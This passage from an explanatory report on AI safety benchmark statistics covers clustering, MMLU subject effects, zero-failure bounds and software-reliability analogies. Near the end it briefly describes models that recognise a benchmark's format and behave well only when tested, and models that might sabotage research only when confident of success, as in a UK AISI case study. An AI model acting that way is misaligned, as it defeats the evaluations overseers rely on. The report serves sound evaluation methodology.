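| Beta-binomial, Beta(1, 19) prior | 0.5% to 6.6% |
| Beta-binomial, uniform prior | 0.6% to 8.5% |

The clustered standard error is the best default for a benchmark with hundreds of clusters and plenty of failures. Outsiders can reproduce it from the published outcomes and cluster labels without agreeing on a prior or on the shape of F. Mixed models require a statistician to check the fit, but they are worth the effort when groupings overlap or when evaluators want to know which grouping matters most.

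When only two of 40 templates have failures, the beta-binomial model seems best, with results reported for at least two priors. Readers can then see the difference between 6.6% and 8.5% and judge how much of the conclusion comes from the data.

### Fifty-seven subjects in MMLU

In June 2026, Lin and colleagues applied partial exchangeability to a much larger benchmark, MMLU, which has 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. They ran six small open models on every question and grouped the subjects into four domains (STEM, humanities, social science and other). They treated questions as independent given the model's accuracy in the subject, and subjects as exchangeable within their domain. Their score is the unweighted average of the 57 subject accuracies.

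As with repeated runs, the error in a score has two parts: the luck of the individual questions, given the latent rates, and the variation in the rates themselves. Lin and colleagues bound the sum with an effective variance,

σ²(eff) = ¼ Σ cᵢ² + σ²(mix)

where cᵢ is the most that changing outcome i could change the score. For a plain average of n outcomes, cᵢ is 1/n and the first term is 1/(4n), the largest variance that the average of n independent outcomes can have. It shrinks as the number of questions grows. The second term, σ²(mix), limits how widely the latent part of the score can vary, and more questions in the same subjects don't reduce it. Lin and colleagues estimated it by fitting a beta-binomial model to the subjects in each domain, separately for each AI model.

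Before using this structure, they checked whether the subject accuracies were stable. They split each subject's questions into random halves, computed the accuracy on each half, and correlated the results across the subjects in a domain. If subjects differed only by luck, accuracy on one half would not predict accuracy on the other. Over 500 splits, the average correlations ranged from 0.66, for Qwen3 0.6B in STEM, to 0.95, for Gemma 3 4B in the humanities.

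These correlations are strong evidence that a model's accuracy really differs between subjects, so the questions can't all share one rate. They don't show that the subjects are exchangeable. Lin and colleagues accept that no single set of results can prove exchangeability, and note that STEM combines subjects as different as college biology and college mathematics.

The table compares the half-widths of three 95% intervals. A half-width is the distance from the score to either end of the interval. The middle half-width is calculated in the usual way from the standard deviation of the 57 subject accuracies, ignoring the domains.

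| Model | Score | Half-width if questions are independent | Half-width from subject accuracies | Lin and colleagues' half-width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 46.5% | 0.82 | 2.5 | 3.29 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 54.6% | 0.83 | 3.9 | 4.79 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 59.5% | 0.82 | 4.4 | 5.20 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 60.3% | 0.82 | 3.0 | 4.01 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 72.5% | 0.75 | 4.0 | 5.26 |
| Qwen3 8B | 76.4% | 0.72 | 3.2 | 4.70 |

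Lin and colleagues' intervals are four to seven times as wide as those that treat items as independent, mostly because the items are clustered by subject. The intervals are also wider because they use a bound that holds for a whole class of distributions, not just the normal one, which multiplies the standard deviation by 2.72 instead of 1.96, and because they replace the two variances with upper limits. The ordinary calculation does neither and still gives half-widths about three to five times the independent ones.

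Even Lin and colleagues' intervals may be too narrow in other respects, because they don't include the uncertainty in the fitted beta distributions and they treat the four domains as fixed. A claim about academic knowledge in general would need to allow for other domains.

The wide intervals apply only when the score is used to estimate performance on subjects outside MMLU. For accuracy on the benchmark itself, the 57 subjects are fixed.

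### Estimating the full score from a random subset

Running every item can be expensive, so evaluators may want to estimate the full benchmark score from a random subset. Lin and colleagues show that the latent term then drops out of the error, which is the subset's average minus the full average. If the full list has N outcomes and the subset has n, each outcome in the subset has weight 1/n − 1/N in this difference and every other outcome has weight −1/N, so the weights add up to zero. Under exchangeability, all the outcomes have the same expected value given the latent rate, so that value cancels. An unusually capable model therefore raises the expected subset score and the expected full score by the same amount.

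With 95% probability, the error is at most

√[(N − n)/(2nN) × ln(2/0.05)]

For 5,000 of MMLU's 14,042 questions, about 36% of a full run, this is 1.54 percentage points. In tests on the actual results, the 95% error averaged 1.06 points across the six models.

This formula works even though MMLU's questions aren't exchangeable across subjects, because the evaluators choose the subset at random. A 1974 inequality by Robert Serfling, which Lin and colleagues cite, gives nearly the same bound for random draws without replacement from any fixed list, regardless of how its items are related. The bound would not apply to a subset made of 20 whole subjects.

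The bound isn't much use for rare failures because it has to hold for any failure rate. If the evaluators ran 100 of the 400 refusal items, the bound would be 11.8 points. At a failure rate of 2%, the standard error of the subset's rate as an estimate of the full benchmark's rate is only 1.2 points.

### Comparing two models on the same clusters

When two models answer the same items, a template that is hard for both raises both failure rates and has little effect on the difference between them. Clustering can therefore widen the interval for each model's failure rate a lot while barely changing the standard error of the difference.

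*How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, September 2026), an audit of the Open LLM Leaderboard, shows how large this effect could be. Yang and Chen studied five versions of the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B, scored on the average of GSM8K and MMLU. The typical correlation between two versions' scores was 0.46 when they simulated new benchmarks by resampling individual items, and 0.92 when they resampled whole MMLU subjects instead.

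If two scores each have variance V and their correlation is r, the variance of their difference is 2V(1 − r). Raising r from 0.46 to 0.92 reduces 1 − r from 0.54 to 0.08, so V could become almost seven times as large without increasing the standard error of the difference. These five versions are closely related, so they probably do poorly on the same subjects. Two unrelated models might overlap much less in the subjects they do poorly on.

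Mandujano Reyes found something similar with six models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Accounting only for the 14 subjects in a mixed-effects model did little to make comparisons between models more precise, because every model had answered questions from every subject. The standard error for a difference between two models was 1.57 points, close to the value for models tested on separate questions. Adding an adjustment for each question reduced it to 1.30 points, because models tend to get the same questions wrong.

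The cancellation fails when a cluster affects the two models differently. For example, if a new model complies with film-dialogue requests that the old one refused, that template raises only the new model's failure rate. Evaluators can account for however much cancels by subtracting one model's outcome from the other's on every item and applying Miller's clustered formula to the differences.

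## What zero failures show when items are dependent

If a newer model passes all 400 items of the refusal benchmark, its observed failure rate is 0%, and its naive and clustered standard errors are also zero because the outcomes don't vary. But a model that fails once in 1,000 requests would pass all 400 items about two times in three, so the evaluators can't conclude that the newer model never fails. They can only calculate how high its failure rate could plausibly be.

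### The bound for independent items

If the outcomes are independent draws at a failure rate p, the chance of n passes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When n independent items all pass, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. At any higher rate, a run with no failures would happen less than 5% of the time. The bound comes from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. For 400 passes, the bound is 0.75%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives the same formula for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a particular side effect.

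A Bayesian who starts with a uniform prior gets practically the same limit, 0.74%.

The bound is little help with rare failures. Kaur calculates that passing all 520 items in AdvBench gives a bound of 0.57%, but a model with a failure rate of 0.1% would still pass them all 59% of the time. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3,000 items, or about 30,000 if the failure rate is 0.01%.

### Four hundred passes from forty templates

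If the ten fillings of a template always pass or fail together, the 400 passes amount to 40 independent results. The bound is then 1 − 0.05^(1/40), or 7.2%, almost ten times as high.

Most benchmarks probably lie somewhere between these extremes. In the beta-binomial model, the chance that all m fillings of a template pass is

b/(a + b) × (b + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (b + m − 1)/(a + b + m − 1)

Each factor is the chance that the next filling passes, given that all the earlier ones did. A value for the intracluster correlation ρ fixes a + b at (1 − ρ)/ρ, leaving only the failure rate μ to find. With ρ = 0.1, a + b is 9 and the bound on μ is 1.07%. At that failure rate, all ten fillings of a template pass 92.8% of the time, and all the fillings of all 40 templates pass 5% of the time.

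Two populations of templates can have the same ρ and different bounds. The highest bound comes from a population in which some templates never fail and all the others share one failure rate, because the failures are then concentrated in the fewest templates. These are the bounds for 40 templates with ten fillings each:

| ρ | Beta-binomial bound | Highest bound for any distribution of template rates |
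|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75% | 0.75% |
| 0.1 | 1.07% | 1.16% |
| 0.348 | 1.9% | 2.7% |
| 0.5 | 2.5% | 3.7% |
| 0.9 | 5.6% | 6.5% |
| 1 | 7.2% | 7.2% |

Kaur recommends the beta-binomial model over putting the effective sample size into the formula for independent items, because the design effect describes only the variance. With ρ = 0.348, the effective sample size of 97 gives a bound of 3.0% under that formula, so the substitution is at least cautious here.

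The 7.2% bound holds for any ρ, as long as the templates are independent of one another. The chance that all ten fillings of a template pass can't be higher than the chance that the first one does, so ten passes are at least as informative as one. The same argument works for authors, but it gives much weaker bounds. If the evaluators assume nothing about how an author's items are related, the bound is 45% when five authors each wrote eight of the templates, and 95% when a single author wrote them all.

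### Why passes can't show how strong the clustering is

For the 400 passes, the bound ranges from 0.75% to 7.2%, depending on ρ. The passes can't narrow that range. The pair-count calculation that gave 0.348 for the older model becomes zero divided by zero when nothing fails. Maximum likelihood can't identify ρ either, because a failure rate of zero makes 400 passes certain for every value of ρ.

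Passes can affect an evaluator's beliefs about ρ if they already know roughly what the failure rate is. At a rate of 2%, the chance of 400 passes is 0.03% if ρ is 0, about 4% in the beta-binomial model if ρ is 0.348, and 45% if ρ is 1. An evaluator who was sure of the 2% rate would therefore take 400 passes as a sign of strong clustering, but wouldn't need the benchmark to estimate the failure rate. An evaluator who doesn't know the rate could instead explain the passes by a low failure rate.

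Evaluators have to get ρ from another source. They could use the older model's value of 0.348, which would give a bound of 1.9% or 2.7%. However, a developer who trains away the widespread failures may leave a few that are specific to one kind of request. The new model could then have a lower failure rate but a higher ρ than the older one.

Estimating ρ involves two difficulties that software engineers have faced for decades. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, discuss systems in which several teams write separate versions of a program, in the hope that the versions won't fail on the same inputs. Experiments had shown that the versions fail together more often than independent programs would, partly because some inputs are hard for every team. Measuring this dependence directly would take as much testing as measuring the system's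 reliability directly. Low dependence in earlier projects also doesn't guarantee low dependence in the next one.

### Testing software for very rare failures

Littlewood and Strigini asked how confident we can be in a computer that controls an aircraft, train or industrial plant after it has run for a period without failing. For civil aircraft, a common requirement was fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour.

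They assume that a program fails at a constant but unknown rate, that it has run for t₀ hours without failing, and that the observer began with no preference among possible rates. The probability that it runs for another t hours without failing is then

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half. A thousand hours without failure therefore gives only an even chance of another thousand. For an even chance of surviving 10⁹ hours, you would have to test the program for 10⁹ hours (about 114,000 years) without failure.

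With a uniform prior on the failure rate, passing 400 independent benchmark items gives a 50% chance that the next 400 will all pass. If the 400 items come from 40 templates, and items from the same template always pass or fail together, there are only 40 independent passes. The chance that 400 items from 400 new templates will all pass is then 9%.

An observer with better prior information can be more confident, but most of that confidence comes from the prior. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, a program must have an even chance of surviving a million hours, and it is tested for a thousand. Under one prior that meets this requirement after the test, the program already had a 45.8% chance of surviving a million hours before the test. The thousand hours without failure raised that chance by about four points.

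The record of the people who built the program is also evidence. If a development method has succeeded in all of ten projects, an observer who began with a uniform prior on its success rate gives it a 92% chance of succeeding next time. Combining this record with the test results helps only modestly. One practical response is to design the surrounding system so that it doesn't depend on extremely reliable software. British nuclear guidelines didn't allow safety-critical software to be assigned a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ per demand.

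### Assessing software without assuming independent tests

Littlewood and Strigini's calculation assumes that failures are independent over time. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) examine what happens if the assessor has some doubt about that assumption.

They use a model by the statistician Jerome Klotz that has two unknowns. One is x, the probability that the software fails on a demand, such as a signal to shut down a reactor. The other is λ, the probability that a failure is followed by another failure. The chance of n passes in a row is

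(1 − x) × [1 − (1 − λ)x/(1 − x)]ⁿ⁻¹

If λ equals x, the tests are independent and the formula reduces to (1 − x)ⁿ. If λ is 1, every test has the same result as the first, like the fillings of a single template that always agree, and the chance of n passes is 1 − x for any n.

The assessor specifies a prior for x and the probabilities that successive tests are positively or negatively correlated, but doesn't have to say how strong the correlation might be. Salako and Zhao then look at every joint prior consistent with those beliefs and report the lowest confidence any of them gives.

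Salako and Zhao use the example of a target failure probability of 10⁻⁴ per demand, which applied to a hardwired backup system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain. If the tests are independent, about 46,000 passes are enough for 99% confidence that the system meets the target. Salako and Zhao imagine three assessors who begin with 60%, 63% and 83% confidence that it does, and who each give a 5% probability to positive correlation between tests and 5% to negative. The lowest confidence consistent with each assessor's beliefs at first rises almost as fast as it would with independent tests. Then it peaks and falls towards zero, even though the system never fails.

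A simpler version in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), also by Salako and Zhao, makes it possible to see why. The assessor is 75% confident that the failure probability is no higher than 10⁻⁵ and wants to know whether it is below 10⁻⁴. With a 5% probability of positive correlation, their worst-case prior gives these results:

| Tests without failure | Lowest confidence if tests are certainly independent | Lowest confidence with 5% doubt |
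|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 88% | 85% |
| 35,000 | 99% | 90% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 85% |
| 500,000 | over 99.9% | 9% |

Even a program with a failure probability of 10⁻⁵ would almost certainly fail at least once in 500,000 independent tests. A program that always repeats its first result would probably pass them all, so seeing no failures makes this kind of dependence far more probable than it was before testing. Salako and Zhao mention that this could happen in practice if the tests are unusually easy or if the method of checking results misses failures. Doubts about negative correlation make almost no difference.

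Confidence doesn't collapse if the software might have no faults, because faultless software also passes any number of tests. If an assessor thinks there is a 70% chance that the software is faultless, with the same 5% doubt, confidence levels off at about 93%.

The collapse depends on putting the entire 5% on the combination of perfect correlation and a failure probability just above the target. Few assessors would believe exactly that, so the result is more useful as a warning than as an estimate. It shows that even a small doubt about independence can limit what more tests of the same kind achieve.

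### What carries over to language models

The warning applies to any benchmark on which all the passes might have one cause. If a model recognizes the benchmark's format and behaves well whenever that format appears, it will pass another thousand such items for the same reason. Similarly, a grader that can't recognize a particular kind of harmful answer will keep passing answers of that kind, however many items are added.

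The Klotz model itself fits benchmarks less well. It assumes correlation between successive tests, but fillings of one template are related wherever they appear in the test order. It also uses a single λ for the whole series. In Salako and Zhao's self-driving car example, a few isolated failures can eventually leave an assessor more confident than no failures would, because they rule out perfect correlation. On a benchmark, isolated failures in several templates don't rule out another template that always fails.

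No one can plausibly claim that a language model is free of faults, as they might for a simple protection system. A developer who finds a failure and retrains the model has to restart the count of failure-free trials. Littlewood and Strigini point out that an attempted repair can introduce a new fault, and that only another long run without failures can give much confidence that it hasn't.

The biggest difference between a reactor and a language model is in how people use them. Statistical testing requires each test case to be as probable as it is in real operation. For a reactor, engineers can study which conditions call for a shutdown and how often they occur. Users of a language model choose what to ask, and some look for requests that make it fail. If one of them publishes such a request, a wording that nobody used last month may be common next month. A bound of 0.75% applies only while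 requests come from the same population as the test items.

Independence is easier to defend if a system returns to the same state between demands. Evaluators can arrange this for language models by starting every run in a fresh context.

### Another filling or another template

Evaluators who can afford more items have to decide where to add them. If every item passes and failures are rare, the beta-binomial model gives a simple answer. The k-th filling of a template lowers the bound by as much as

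(1 − ρ) / (1 + (k − 2)ρ)

items from new templates. This is the ratio of two logarithms: that of the k-th factor in the product for m passes, and that of the first. With ρ = 0.348, an eleventh filling is worth 0.16 of an item from a new template. With ρ = 0.1 it is worth 0.47, and with ρ = 0.9 only 0.01.

If the costs are equal, a new template is therefore better than another filling unless ρ is zero. If ρ is 0.348, the eleventh filling is better only when an item from a new template costs more than six times as much.

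Inventing a template usually takes more work than filling one, because someone has to think of it. Suppose it takes t times as much work as filling the template once. For a fixed total amount of work, the design effect formula gives the smallest variance with about √[t(1 − ρ)/ρ] fillings per template. If t is 20, that is about six fillings when ρ is 0.348 and 19 or 20 when ρ is 0.05.

These calculations require a guess at ρ, which evaluators can avoid by using 400 templates with one filling each. If there are no failures, the bound is then 0.75% whatever ρ is. With 80 templates and five fillings each, the bound is between 0.75% and 3.7%, depending on ρ. Extra fillings are most useful after a template has produced a failure, when evaluators want to know what fraction of its fillings fail.

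The same formula applies to authors. If one author has written 400 items and items by the same author have a ρ of 0.005, that author's next item counts for about a third as much as a new author's item from a new template.

### Bounds in recent safety reports

Developers rarely publish enough data for readers to calculate even the simple bound. In the nine public safety disclosures that Kaur reviewed, only one result included exact counts of both failures and trials.

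*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which proposes a protocol for automated evaluation, shows how much the choice of unit affects the bound. One test checked whether the evaluator would accept a signal when none was present. It made no such mistake on 20 physical components, which gives an upper bound of 13.9% on the rate of false acceptance. Counting 54 combinations of component and operating regime would have lowered the bound to 5.4%. The researchers used the 20 components, compared the resulting bound with a tolerance of 20% that they had set in advance, and limited their claim to the kinds of component they sampled. Counting components is the cautious choice, but it still assumes that the 20 components are independent.

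Larger benchmarks can have the same problem. *CuRSE-Bench* (2026), which tests for cultural blind spots in the safety evaluation of image generators, has 10,709 culture-specific prompts based on only 1,452 descriptions of harm. If a model passed every prompt, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 0.03% counting prompts and 0.2% counting descriptions. *CuRSE-Bench* bases its significance claims on clusters instead of prompts. This hardly changed the main effect, which went from 0.82 to 0.80, but that effect was present in 74% of the clusters, while a rare failure could easily be confined to one or two.

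When there are a few failures, evaluators can use the exact binomial interval, which extends the zero-failure bound and also assumes independence. *PresenceBench* (2026), a study of how language models adapt to a user's state, reports 13 safety failures in 360 human-rated cases, or 3.6%, with an interval from 1.9% to 6.1%. The failures were concentrated in DeepSeek, so the pooled interval describes a particular mixture of models. A single model's results are more relevant to someone who plans to use only that model. For Claude, which had 3 failures in 90 cases, the interval runs from 0.7% to 9.4%.

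Independence is easier to justify for repeated runs. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) also applies the exact method to repeated samples from a language model. In one case, none of the samples was harmful, so the lower bound was zero. If the samples are separate runs of one prompt, independence is reasonable, but the upper bound applies only to that prompt.

In red-teaming, people or programs actively try to make a model misbehave. An expert who tries 100 prompts, each based on the model's last answer, has carried out one trial by Kaur's definition. If none of them makes the model misbehave, the upper bound on the failure rate is 95% for one trial, but treating the prompts as independent trials would lower it to 3%. Another independent trial would need a fresh start with a different operator or seed.

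The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) looked for sabotage by models acting as research assistants inside an AI company and found no confirmed cases. The researchers varied parts of the scenarios, such as the purpose of the research, so runs that share the remaining parts may be related in the same way as fillings of a template. The lack of confirmed cases made it hard to tune the language models that graded the transcripts, and the researchers relied on human review for the sabotage results. If reviewers catch only half of all failures, the bound for n independent runs doubles from 3/n to 6/n. UK AISI adds that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success. Such a model would pass any number of scenarios that never gave it that confidence.
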